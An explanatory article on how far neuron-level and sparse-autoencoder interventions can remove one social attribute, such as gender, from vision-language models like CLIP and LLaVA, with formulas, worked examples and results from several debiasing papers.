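# How far neuron-level interventions isolate one concept in vision-language models

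## What would it mean to change one concept alone in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some VLMs match images with descriptions, which lets an image search find photographs for a typed phrase. Others write answers to questions about an image. Both kinds learn from very large collections of images and text, and they pick up the social patterns in them. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang et al., 2026) gives an example from CLIP, a widely used matching model. A search for "A photo of a CEO" returns mostly men, although the phrase doesn't mention gender.

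Retraining a large model to correct such results takes a lot of computation. An and colleagues propose to avoid this by finding the units that respond to gender and switching them off while the model runs, without changing its weights. This isolates gender only if those units encode little else. If they also encode age, or help distinguish an office from a kitchen, switching them off disturbs those concepts too.

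### How the models represent a picture

Radford, Kim and colleagues presented CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It consists of two encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. The team trained both on 400 million images paired with texts from the internet. At each step the model receives a batch of N pairs, and training adjusts the encoders so that the vectors of the N true pairs point in similar directions while the vectors of the N² − N false pairings point apart. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues chose, 32,768, each step includes more than a billion false pairings. The measure of agreement between an image I and a text t is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

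$$\text{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To search a collection, a program computes the query's vector, compares it with each picture's vector and returns the pictures with the highest similarity.

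This procedure does not separate the meaning of "CEO" from how the photographs that accompany the word look. If most of those photographs show men, an encoder matches the true pairs better when it places "CEO" nearer to male faces, so training pushes it toward that placement.

A generative VLM adds a language model that writes text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the best-known examples, LLaVA, which uses a CLIP image encoder. The encoder turns a picture into a set of feature vectors Z, and a trained matrix W converts them into H = W·Z, a sequence of "visual tokens", each the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model reads the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. The first stage of training changed only W, using 595,000 image-text pairs. The second stage also trained the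 language model but kept the image encoder frozen. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats this combination of encoder, shallow projector (here W) and language model as a minimal template.

An intervention in the image encoder changes the visual tokens but not what the language model has learned from text. Switching off the encoder's gender units might stop the model from distinguishing men from women in a picture, but the model might still associate the word "nurse" with women.

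### Neurons that carry several concepts

A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs one number for each input or token. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in CLIP's image encoder, partly by collecting the pictures that activated each one most. Some neurons responded to one subject in almost any form. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. Other neurons responded to age or gender. Goh and colleagues used "gender" to mean both people who present as that gender and concepts associated with it. For ethnicity, they mainly found neurons tied to regions of the world.

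Findings like these make it plausible to look for a gender neuron and switch it off, but switching off a neuron can also affect unrelated concepts. In the same study, Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the encoder's last convolutional layer and could interpret 76% of them (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). They judged another 18% polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts, and could not yet make sense of the remaining 6%. One polysemantic neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, so setting its output to zero would remove some of the encoder's response to all three.

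Related concepts can also share a neuron, and for social attributes this is probably the more common problem. Goh and colleagues labeled more than 400 images for a neuron they associated with East Africa. The neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium-strength responses, which were far more common, were mostly to ethnicity. Zeroing this neuron to reduce ethnic bias would also change how CLIP handles geography.

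The figure of 18% may understate how much neurons mix concepts, because it is based on what activates a neuron rather than on how the neuron affects the model's output. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* traces each neuron's influence on the output through the later attention heads, and reports that each neuron corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. The effect on the output is the more relevant measurement for anyone who plans to switch neurons off.

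Selectivity can also be measured. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes* (Aravindan, 2025) uses deliberately simple images so that their features are easy to separate. It divides a neuron's response to each feature by its total response to all of them, then takes the Shannon entropy of these shares. The entropy is 0 when the neuron responds to only one feature and highest when it responds equally to all.

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a direction across several neurons and the directions overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Zeroing the first neuron would delete the first concept, but it would also change the other two to (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87), making them exact opposites.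 Some concepts may have no dedicated neuron. CLIP often recognizes photographs taken in San Francisco, yet OpenAI found no "San Francisco" neuron and suspects that the information lies along a direction or in some more complicated shape.

### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an added network that researchers train to pull such overlapping directions apart. It rewrites a vector v from inside the model as a longer vector z, and then rebuilds v from z. In the version that An and colleagues use, the encoder and decoder are

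$$z=\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b_1)\right),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}z+b_2$$

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned values, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is an SAE feature. Several papers call these entries neurons too, although they are not units of the original model. An and colleagues make z eight times as long as v in their main experiments, so a vector of 512 numbers becomes 4,096 features. In its basic form, training minimizes

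$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes activity in z, so that only a few features are active for any one input. (An and colleagues use a refinement, the Matryoshka SAE, which applies the first term at several dictionary sizes at once.)

The hope that each feature would carry one concept comes from both parts of this design. The longer vector has room for concepts that had to share neurons in the original model. The penalty on activity favors giving a recurring pattern, such as a beard, a feature of its own, because one active feature costs less than a combination of several. Switching a feature off is also a tidy operation. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, write the rebuilt vector as a sum:

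$$\hat v=\sum_j f_j\,n_j+b$$

Here n_j is feature j's fixed direction, and f_j is how active the feature is. Setting f_j to zero removes that feature's term from the rebuilt vector and leaves the other terms unchanged. However, n_j may also partly encode another attribute.

Joseph and colleagues also compared SAE features with ordinary neurons. They set individual units in layer 11 of a CLIP image encoder to chosen values and measured which of about 5,000 vocabulary concepts became more probable. In a sample of a quarter of the units of each kind, steering neurons promoted about 50 concepts and steering features promoted about 550. Part of that advantage comes from the SAE having many more features than the layer has neurons. Only 1,322 of 12,000 features met the threshold for steerability, and Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can score well on their measure while promoting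 concepts as unrelated as "carrot" and "organization".

The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and does not include human categories. If long hair and female gender usually occur together, one feature for the combination may work as well as two separate ones. An and colleagues use social labels only after training, to select features that are active for one group and not for the others. After training on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, they found that a feature they had selected for women also represented hairstyle.

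### How to score a skewed search

MaxSkew is a common score for bias in retrieval. It compares the share of each group a among the first k images, written p_a, with a target share q_a, and keeps the largest log ratio:

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_a\;\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

Suppose a search returns 1,000 images, 600 of men and 400 of women, and the target is half of each. The log ratio to the target is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 for men and ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223 for women. The score is the larger value, 0.182, which An and colleagues would report as 18.2 because they multiply scores by 100. A perfect match with the target scores 0. In their own run, unmodified CLIP scored 33.5 for gender on prompts about occupations. By the same formula, that corresponds to a result list in which about 70% of the people have the same gender.

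An and colleagues measure these scores on FairFace, a dataset of face photographs labelled with two genders, nine age groups and seven race groups. Scores for different attributes are not directly comparable, because the same score can mean a different surplus of images. A score of 18.2 always means that the most over-represented group has 1.2 times its target share. For gender, that is 60% instead of 50%, a surplus of 100 images in 1,000. For seven race groups with equal targets, it is 17.1% instead of 14.3%, a surplus of about 29. The highest possible score also rises with the number of groups, and the make-up of the collection gives each attribute a different starting score. The values below are calculated from the group shares that An and colleagues list for their evaluation images, assuming equal targets for all groups.

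| Attribute | Groups | Target share | MaxSkew × 100 if one group fills the results | MaxSkew × 100 if the results mirror the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50% | 69.3 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 14.3% | 194.6 | 28.5 |
| Age | 9 | 11.1% | 219.7 | 102.6 |

The age value in the last column is high because people aged 20 to 29 make up 31% of the images. For occupation prompts, An and colleagues leave out the youngest and oldest groups, which lowers the two age values to 194.6 and about 80.5. A five-point drop therefore means something different for each attribute, and so does a 10% drop, because race and age scores start from a floor that does not depend on the model.

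MaxSkew also measures only the most over-represented group. If one race group makes up 20% of the results, the score is 33.6 whether the other six groups share the rest evenly or one of them is missing.

### What isolation requires

An intervention isolates gender if it changes the targeted gender bias, leaves other attributes such as age and race unchanged, and preserves the model's general ability. A fall in age bias counts against isolation just as a rise does, because it is evidence that the units carry more than gender. A company that wants fairer search results may welcome the fall, but the same intervention could increase age bias on other images.

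The requirement that the model keep its abilities matters because damage can look like fairness. If an intervention damaged CLIP so badly that it ranked pictures at random, the results would mirror the collection, and the gender score would fall to about zero in a collection with equal numbers of men and women. An and colleagues pass on a mixture of the original vector and the one rebuilt by the SAE. When the rebuilt vector entirely replaced the original in CLIP's image encoder, the gender score fell from 18.8 to 10.6, but accuracy on Imagenette, an easy test with ten kinds of object, fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. When the rebuilt vector made up 60% of the mixture, the gender score was 14.2 and accuracy was 97.5%. Judging by the gender score alone would therefore favor full replacement, even though it does far more damage.

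Rebuilding a vector from its features changes it somewhat even when every feature stays on, so requiring everything else to stay the same would be too strict. An intervention should instead be compared with a matched control, such as the same procedure with randomly chosen features switched off. It isolates a concept if the target changes while other attributes and general ability match the control.

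"Switching off gender" can also mean either removing a biased association, such as the link between "CEO" and male faces, or removing all knowledge of gender, so that nothing in the model's vectors distinguishes a man from a woman. Removing all knowledge would also break searches that ought to depend on gender, such as "a woman in a red coat". MaxSkew on neutral prompts measures only the association. To see how much knowledge remained, An and colleagues tested how accurately they could still predict gender from CLIP's image vectors. The accuracy was 95.9% for the original vectors, 95.2% for the 60% mixture and 92.7% for the fully rebuilt ones. For race, the figures were 71.0%, 70.8% and 62.6%. At the 60% setting, searches became less skewed while the vectors kept nearly all their information about gender.

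The concept under test depends on the labels as well. The gender, age and race labels in these datasets record what annotators perceived in a picture, which need not match how the people pictured would describe themselves. An and colleagues write of "perceived gender and age" for one of their question-answering tests, and they list the lack of finer and more inclusive labels as a limitation of their work. A feature that correlates with the label "female" may respond to hair, make-up or clothing, which are among the cues annotators could see.

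## How are the neurons for a social attribute found and switched off?

In their DeBiasLens method, An and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on faces, use labeled images to pick the features that go with each social group, and then change the values of those features while the model runs. Other researchers score the model's own neurons, or measure how the output changes when they alter a component. These methods use different evidence that a unit belongs to an attribute, but none directly checks that it belongs to that attribute alone.

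### The DeBiasLens selection rule

For CLIP's image encoder, the main SAE learns from the last-layer vectors of 86,744 FairFace photographs. To select features for a group g with S_g labeled images, An and colleagues count the images in which feature j is active, meaning that its value x is not zero. The feature passes for that group if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{S_g}\mathbb{I}\left(x_{i,j}\neq 0\right)\;\ge\;\lfloor \tau S_g\rfloor$$

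The symbol 𝕀 adds 1 for each image in which the feature is active, and τ is the required share of images, 0.9 in the main experiments. The features that pass for group g form the set E_g. The rule then removes every feature that also passes for another group of the same attribute:

$$N_g=E_g\setminus\bigcup_{h\neq g}E_h$$

The method selects the feature remaining in N_g with the highest mean activation over the group's images. The "gender neurons" in the main experiments are therefore two SAE features, one for women and one for men, and the "race neurons" are seven features.

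A small invented example shows how the rule behaves. Suppose there are 100 photographs of women, 100 of men and three features.

| Feature | Active in women's images | Active in men's images | Mean activation, women | Mean activation, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 97 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| B | 94 | 85 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| C | 91 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.03 |

With τ at 0.9, feature A passes for both groups, so the rule removes it. A may just respond to faces. Features B and C pass for women only, and the rule selects B because its mean activation is higher. But B is also active in 85 of the 100 men's images, and C is a much better sign that a picture shows a woman. The rule selects B anyway because it ignores a feature's activity in the other group unless it reaches the threshold, and it ranks features by mean activation within one group, not by the difference between the two. The men's group gets no feature,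 because only A passed for it.

A lower τ makes it easier for a feature to pass, but also easier for it to pass for both groups, in which case the rule removes it. At τ = 0.1, A and B both pass for both groups, so the rule removes them and chooses C. An and colleagues describe 0.1 as the optimal threshold in one comparison, but they use 0.9 and report that skew scores stayed largely stable across thresholds.

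A high threshold also excludes features that are informative but appear in only some of a group's images. A feature for beards that is active in 40% of men's images and no women's images would be strong evidence of gender, but it would fail a threshold of 0.9. The SAE that An and colleagues use keeps 20 features active. If that holds for every image, at most 22 features can be active in 90% of a group's images (20 / 0.9 ≈ 22.2). So the candidates are few and very common, and much of the information about gender can remain in features that fail the threshold. This would be consistent with how well a classifier could still predict gender from the fully rebuilt vectors.

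The rule compares groups only within one attribute. To choose a feature for people aged 60 to 69, it checks the other age groups but does not compare men with women. If 70% of the people in that age group are men, a feature that is active for every man and two-thirds of the women reaches 90% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.67 ≈ 0.9) and passes as an age feature. Even in a balanced group, a feature could be active for everyone but much stronger for men. An and colleagues found that ten of 25 age features (40%) were skewed toward one gender. They also note that their evaluation images have uneven gender ratios within age groups, although men and women are equally common overall. Since FairFace labels each picture with both age and gender, an added filter could require an age feature to respond equally to men and women of that age.

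### Activation statistics on the model's own neurons

This kind of selection doesn't require an SAE. In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) looked for specialized neurons in the feed-forward layers of two generative VLMs, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. Their five categories were kinds of image, not social attributes: common scenes, medical images, documents, driving scenes, and satellite or aerial pictures.

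For each neuron, they calculated the share of tokens in each category for which its output was above zero. They then measured selectivity much as Aravindan does, by taking the entropy of the five shares after scaling them to add up to 1:

$$\text{DAPE}=-\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i\log p_i$$

Huo and colleagues measured the share of each category's tokens on which a neuron is active. They kept the 1% of neurons whose shares had the lowest entropy across the five categories, and assigned a neuron to a category if its share there exceeded a threshold. A neuron that is active on 30% of medical tokens and 1% of the tokens in each other category has an entropy of about 0.53. The maximum is 1.61, for a neuron that is equally active in all five. Because the entropy depends only on the ratios between the shares, a neuron that is active on 3% of medical tokens and 0.1% of the tokens in each other category also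 has an entropy of about 0.53, even though it is active a tenth as often.

They then switched these neurons off and measured how far the vectors in the model's last layer moved, as a percentage of their original length. As a control, they switched off the same number of random neurons. The results for LLaVA-NeXT, with the specialized neurons off in every part of the model, were:

| Category | Change in last-layer vectors, specialized neurons | Change, random neurons | Task score before | Task score after |
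|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial | 49.9% | 32.8% | 42.5 | 38.5 |
| Documents | 46.8% | 21.8% | 59.2 | 57.0 |
| Driving | 35.7% | 16.0% | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| Medical | 31.0% | 18.9% | 34.4 | 34.5 |
| Common scenes | 17.2% | 8.4% | 74.9 | 73.5 |

Switching off the specialized neurons changed the vectors more than switching off random ones in every category. The effect on the answers was small, and the score for driving scenes rose. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models do not make full use of the specialized information. Alternatively, the neurons may respond to the category without carrying what the model needs to answer the questions. In either case, a neuron's selectivity is weak evidence of how much the output depends on it.

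The same applies to DeBiasLens, which also selects neurons by activation alone. For comparison, An and colleagues adapted MMNeuron to gender and tested it on a larger CLIP model. On occupation prompts, it lowered the gender skew from 31.5 to 23.5, while DeBiasLens on the image encoder lowered it to 20.4. Ordinary neurons chosen by activation can therefore affect a bias score too.

### Gradients of a gap between groups

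Selecting neurons by their effect on the output avoids part of this problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, did this for BERT and RoBERTa, two text-only models that fill in a missing word. A typical prompt is "The Gender of this lonely person is", followed by a blank. The model gives a probability to each of two words for the blank, such as "female" and "male", and the gap between them is

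$$G(w)=\left|P(d_1\mid w)-P(d_2\mid w)\right|$$

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two words and w is the value of one neuron. The method raises the neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 small steps and adds up the gradients of the gap along the way. Written as an integral, the score is

$$\text{IG}^2(w)=w\int_0^1 G'(sw)\,ds=G(w)-G(0)$$

The last equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score is the gap with the neuron at its normal value minus the gap with the neuron at zero. If these gaps are 0.80 and 0.74, the score is 0.06. A positive score means the neuron widens the gap on this prompt, and a negative score means the neuron narrows it.

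To check the method, Liu and colleagues changed the values of the selected neurons in FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text meant to reduce bias. For gender with negative adjectives, setting the neurons to zero reduced the gap by 22.98%, and doubling their values increased it by 29.05%. Making the same changes to an equal number of randomly chosen other neurons had little effect. This is good evidence that the selected neurons influence the gap.

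A neuron that widens the gap between "female" and "male" may also widen the gap between "young" and "old", and a score calculated from the gender words doesn't measure that second effect. One could score the same neurons for age and discard those that score high on both. The equality above holds only for one neuron at a time. When several neurons are set to zero together, later layers can respond in ways that the individual scores do not predict.

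### Causal mediation

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen component, called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used it to study gender bias in language models, with individual neurons and attention heads as mediators. (An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between words or image regions.) Much of the effect passed through relatively few components.

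Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, brought the method to GLIP, a vision-language model that detects objects. Write B(x, m) for the bias score with input x and mediator value m, and x′ for an input from which the researchers have removed the gender cue. The two effects are then

$$\text{Direct}=B(x',m(x))-B(x,m(x)),\qquad \text{Indirect}=B(x,m(x'))-B(x,m(x))$$

The direct effect is measured by changing the input while the mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect is measured by keeping the input the same and giving the mediator the value it would have had with the changed input. The bias score is the sum, over all objects, of the difference between how often the model wrongly detects the object in pictures of men and in pictures of women. On MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the score was 1.434. Between random halves of the men's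 pictures it was 0.278, and between random halves of the women's it was 0.359, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of the score could appear without any difference in gender.

Masking the people in the pictures lowered the score to 0.967, a fall of 32.57%. Replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text lowered it to 1.212, a fall of 15.48%. Weng and colleagues obtained about 53% of the effect of masking by intervening on the image encoder's attention heads without changing the input. From this they concluded that the image side contributes more to gender bias than the text side and is the better place to reduce it.

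This evidence is causal but coarse. The mediators were all the attention heads up to a given layer, not single neurons, and masking a person removes age, skin color, clothing and posture along with gender. The experiment therefore locates components that carry information about people, but it can't separate those for gender from those for age.

A large indirect effect may not show where to intervene, either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked generative VLMs whether a photo contained, for example, a female doctor, and then reversed the gender word in the question. They replaced one layer's activations with a mixture that included the activations from the original question, and measured the indirect effect as the change in the model's preference for "yes". They also tried to reduce bias by intervening at each of six layers in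 LLaVA-1.5-7B. The correlation between a layer's indirect effect and the reduction in bias was only 0.33. Intervening at layer 16 of the language model hardly changed the bias, although that layer had the second-largest indirect effect. Intervening at vision encoder layers with small indirect effects reduced the bias by a large amount.

Six layers are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.66 to 0.90, so the relationship could still be strong. The result for layer 16 is still a clear counterexample to the idea that the largest mediator is the best target. Zhao and colleagues advise against using their layer scores to choose targets without a separate test.

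### When a score hides the direction of an effect

A neuron can respond strongly to an attribute and reduce a stereotype instead of supporting it. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, ran into this problem in three small language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". For neuron i, their score is

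$$\text{BiasScore}_i=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left|\mu\!\left(a^{(1)}_{i,p}\right)-\mu\!\left(a^{(2)}_{i,p}\right)\right|$$

P is the set of prompt pairs, and μ is the neuron's average activation over the words of a prompt. Because the score uses the absolute difference, a neuron that is two units more active for "Muslim" scores the same as one that is two units more active for "Christian". Even the sign would not show whether a neuron pushes the answer toward the stereotype or away from it, because greater activity for one group can do either.

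Suppose two neurons have the same score, but one raises a stereotype measure by three points and the other lowers it by three. If their contributions add, zeroing both has no net effect. Zeroing only one changes the measure by three points, but the score doesn't show whether it rises or falls.

Martra and colleagues zeroed the neurons with the highest scores for religion and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. The ambiguous questions lack the information needed to answer, and the disambiguated ones include it. The BBQ score is positive when the answers lean toward the stereotype and negative when they lean away from it.

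| Model | Neurons zeroed | Religion bias, ambiguous | Religion bias, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons reduced the bias on ambiguous questions, but zeroing forty increased it. In the larger model, zeroing five neurons made the bias slightly worse, while zeroing twenty reduced it sharply on ambiguous questions and reversed its sign on disambiguated ones. Individual answers also varied when Martra and colleagues zeroed five neurons selected for race in the smaller model. In one continuation, a police officer searched a Black man instead of threatening to shoot him. Another, about a Latino family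 moving into a neighborhood, contained open hostility that was absent from the original model's version.

They attribute this to the score selecting neurons with opposite effects. That is plausible, but they did not test zeroing random neurons, so some of the change may be general disturbance or noise in the test. They do show that zeroing so few neurons does little harm to general ability. In the smaller model, scores on five general tests averaged 99.49% of their original level, with at most 40 of 131,072 neurons zeroed in any bias experiment.

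The interventions were less confined to one attribute. In Salamandra-2B, a model trained largely on Spanish, zeroing neurons selected for age changed the religion score on ambiguous Spanish questions. The score was −9.72% with no neurons off, −14.81% with five age neurons off and −7.87% with twenty off. The sets of selected neurons also overlap. For the Llama models, Martra and colleagues took the top 1% for each category and divided the number of neurons that two categories share by the number that appear in either. The results ranged from 0.204 to 0.324. For two sets of equal size, those values mean that 34% to 49% of one category's neurons also belong to the other, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that at least two-thirds of each category's neurons are unique to it.

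Some scores do include a direction. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) looks for neurons that help BERT models complete a sentence with the stereotyped group. According to Martra and colleagues, it finds one to three neurons per stereotype, and zeroing them consistently makes the model less confident in that completion. A score based on the model's output can still lack a direction. *NEAT* (2025) measures how much each neuron changes the probabilities of male and female words, but it adds up absolute changes, so a neuron that makes "he" more likely and one that makes it less likely can both count as male-stereotypical.

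### What zeroing changes in the vector

In the ordinary rebuilt vector v̂, each feature j contributes a term z_j d_j, its value times its decoder vector. Zeroing the set S of selected features gives v̂ − Σ z_j d_j, with the sum over S. DeBiasLens then mixes this with the original vector, using the weight α:

$$v'=\alpha\Big(\hat v-\sum_{j\in S}z_jd_j\Big)+(1-\alpha)v$$

Subtracting v from both sides gives the total change:

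$$v'-v=\underbrace{\alpha(\hat v-v)}_{\text{reconstruction term}}\;-\;\underbrace{\alpha\sum_{j\in S}z_jd_j}_{\text{feature term}}$$

The reconstruction term depends only on how well the SAE rebuilds the vector, so it is the same whichever features the researchers select, and only the feature term comes from the attribute neurons.

For example, if v = (2.0, 1.0), the rebuilt vector is (1.8, 1.3), and the one selected feature has value 0.5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), then with α = 0.6, as in the main experiments, the reconstruction term is 0.6 × (−0.2, 0.3) = (−0.12, 0.18). The feature term subtracts 0.6 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.18, 0.24), so the new vector is (1.70, 0.94). Selecting a different feature would change the feature term but not the reconstruction term. If the selected feature is inactive for a picture, the reconstruction term is the only change to v.

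A feature for women may be inactive in many pictures of men and in pictures without people, but DeBiasLens still alters the vectors of all these pictures. An and colleagues say that the rebuilt vector may move toward the SAE's training data, and they mix in the original vector to preserve its information. An SAE trained on faces would probably have larger reconstruction errors on other kinds of images, which may explain much of the loss in object recognition at high values of α. Raising α to strengthen the effect of the selected features also strengthens the reconstruction term.

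One could avoid the reconstruction term by subtracting the feature term directly from the original vector:

$$v'=v-\alpha\sum_{j\in S}z_jd_j$$

This version would leave a picture unchanged when none of the selected features is active. It would not make the intervention specific to one attribute, because a decoder vector d_j can carry both age and gender. The split is also exact only for the vector. Search rankings and written answers depend on the vector in more complicated ways, so subtraction can't divide a change in MaxSkew into the same two parts.

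### Alternatives to zero

Zero is only one possible replacement value. The following choices all keep the same reconstruction term and change only the feature term.

| Intervention | New value of feature j | Feature term |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | −α Σ z_j d_j |
| Mean ablation | the feature's average, z̄_j | −α Σ (z_j − z̄_j) d_j |
| Negative value | γ, below zero | −α Σ (z_j − γ) d_j |
| Graded scaling | c·z_j, with c between 0 and 1 | −α(1 − c) Σ z_j d_j |

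Mean ablation removes the differences between pictures but keeps the feature's average contribution. This can matter a great deal for an ordinary neuron. If its output is normally close to 4, later layers have adapted to that level, and zeroing it creates a state that rarely occurred in training. The choice between zeroing and mean ablation matters less in a CLIP search, because the two differ by the same vector, α Σ z̄_j d_j, for every picture. If CLIP compared raw dot products from this layer, that vector would add the same amount to every picture's score and leave the ranking unchanged. The actual ranking can still differ somewhat because CLIP processes the layer's output further and divides the result by its length.

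Negative values do more than remove a feature, because they push every vector in the opposite direction, even when the feature was inactive. An and colleagues allow them for a stronger effect, but in their test on InternVL2-8B, a generative VLM, negative values greatly lowered the score on the perception part of MME, a general test of image understanding. The unmodified model scored 1,647, and it scored 1,664 with all the selected gender features at zero and α at 0.2. With negative values, it scored 524. That score was exactly the same for every α they tested from 0.2 to 0.8, which suggests that the model had stopped using the picture in any meaningful way.

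Graded scaling is gentler than switching neurons off, and it allows a different factor for each neuron. Martra and colleagues propose it as the next step for their method, using prompt pairs where it is known beforehand which prompt produces the biased answer. Researchers could then weaken only the neurons that increase bias.

In CLIP, the geometry of the vectors offers a way to estimate the direction of an effect before intervening. Suppose the SAE works directly on the final image vector, and t is the text vector for "A photo of a CEO". Before CLIP adjusts for length, zeroing feature j changes the match between picture and text by

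$$-\alpha\,z_j\,\langle d_j,t\rangle$$

If a feature for women has a negative product with t, it lowers the scores of women's pictures in this search, and zeroing it raises them. If the product is positive, the feature partly offsets a disadvantage caused by other features, and zeroing it skews the result further. The sign can change from one query to the next, but DeBiasLens selects features without using any query, so it can't take the sign into account.

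## How can a test tell a single-concept effect from a general disturbance?

Suppose researchers switch off CLIP's gender features and find that gender skew falls sharply while age skew falls a little. Age skew may have fallen because the gender features also carry information about age. But general damage to the vectors could also lower it by making the ranking more random, and so closer to the make-up of the collection. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can target each attribute in turn, measure all the attributes each time, and repeat the procedure with randomly chosen features.

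### A table of targets and measurements

The results fit in a table whose columns show the targeted attribute and whose rows show the measured attribute. The values below are invented. They are changes in MaxSkew, multiplied by 100, so a negative number means less skew.

| Measured attribute | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off | Random features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
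| Gender | −9.0 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Age | −4.0 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Race | −2.5 | −2.0 | −5.5 | −1.5 |

If each set of features carried only its own attribute, the values on the diagonal (−9.0, −6.0 and −5.5) would be large and the other values would match the random column. Let Δ_{m,t} be the change in attribute m when researchers switch off the features for attribute t, and R_m the average change in m with random features off. The part of the change that depends on which features they chose is

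$$D_{m,t}=\Delta_{m,t}-R_m$$

One can then divide the change in the target by the average size of the changes in the other K − 1 attributes:

$$\text{Ratio}_t=\frac{|D_{t,t}|}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq t}|D_{m,t}|}$$

The absolute values matter because a rise in age skew and a fall in race skew would otherwise cancel out.

| Measured attribute | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
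|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −7.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Age | −1.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Race | −1.0 | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| Ratio before subtracting the control | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Ratio after subtracting the control | 7.0 | 3.0 | 16.0 |

Before the subtraction, the race features look the least selective, and afterwards they look the most selective. The ratio of 16 is unreliable, though, because its denominator is only 0.25. If random draws vary by half a point, the true off-target change could easily be zero or twice as large. The average can also hide a large change in one attribute. An intervention that changes age by 2.0 and leaves race alone has the same average as one that changes both by 1.0, so the full table should accompany the ratio.

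Points of MaxSkew are not comparable across attributes, so it also helps to divide each change by that score's usual variation between random draws. If the gender score varies by 0.5 and the age score by 1.0, the −7.0 change in gender is 14 times the usual variation, while the −1.0 change in age is no larger than it. A full table would need a row for general ability, such as accuracy in recognizing objects. Each column also needs its own random control, because DeBiasLens switches off two features for gender and seven for race.

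### The same table for a language model

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a table of this kind in *RAVEL* for facts encoded in a language model. Their test covers five types of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and occupations, each with at least four attributes. The attributes include a laureate's gender and an occupation's gender bias.

Suppose researchers think they have found a feature for a city's continent. They give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", but set the feature to the value it has for a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature carries the continent, the model should answer "Asia". They then make the same change while the model completes "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". With E for the original entity (Paris), E′ for the entity that supplies the feature's value (Tokyo) and A_E for the value of attribute A for E, the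 scores for attribute A are

$$\text{Cause}=\Pr[\text{output}=A_{E'}],\qquad \text{Iso}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\Pr[\text{output}=A^*_{E}]$$

$$\text{Disentangle}=\tfrac12(\text{Cause}+\text{Iso})$$

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding features in the 2023 language model Llama2-7B. They scored each method separately on entities that were not in the training data and on new prompts about familiar entities.

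| Method | What it changes | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | The whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE | SAE features chosen by a linear classifier | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DBM | Single dimensions of the vector, chosen for Cause | 52.2% | 49.8% |
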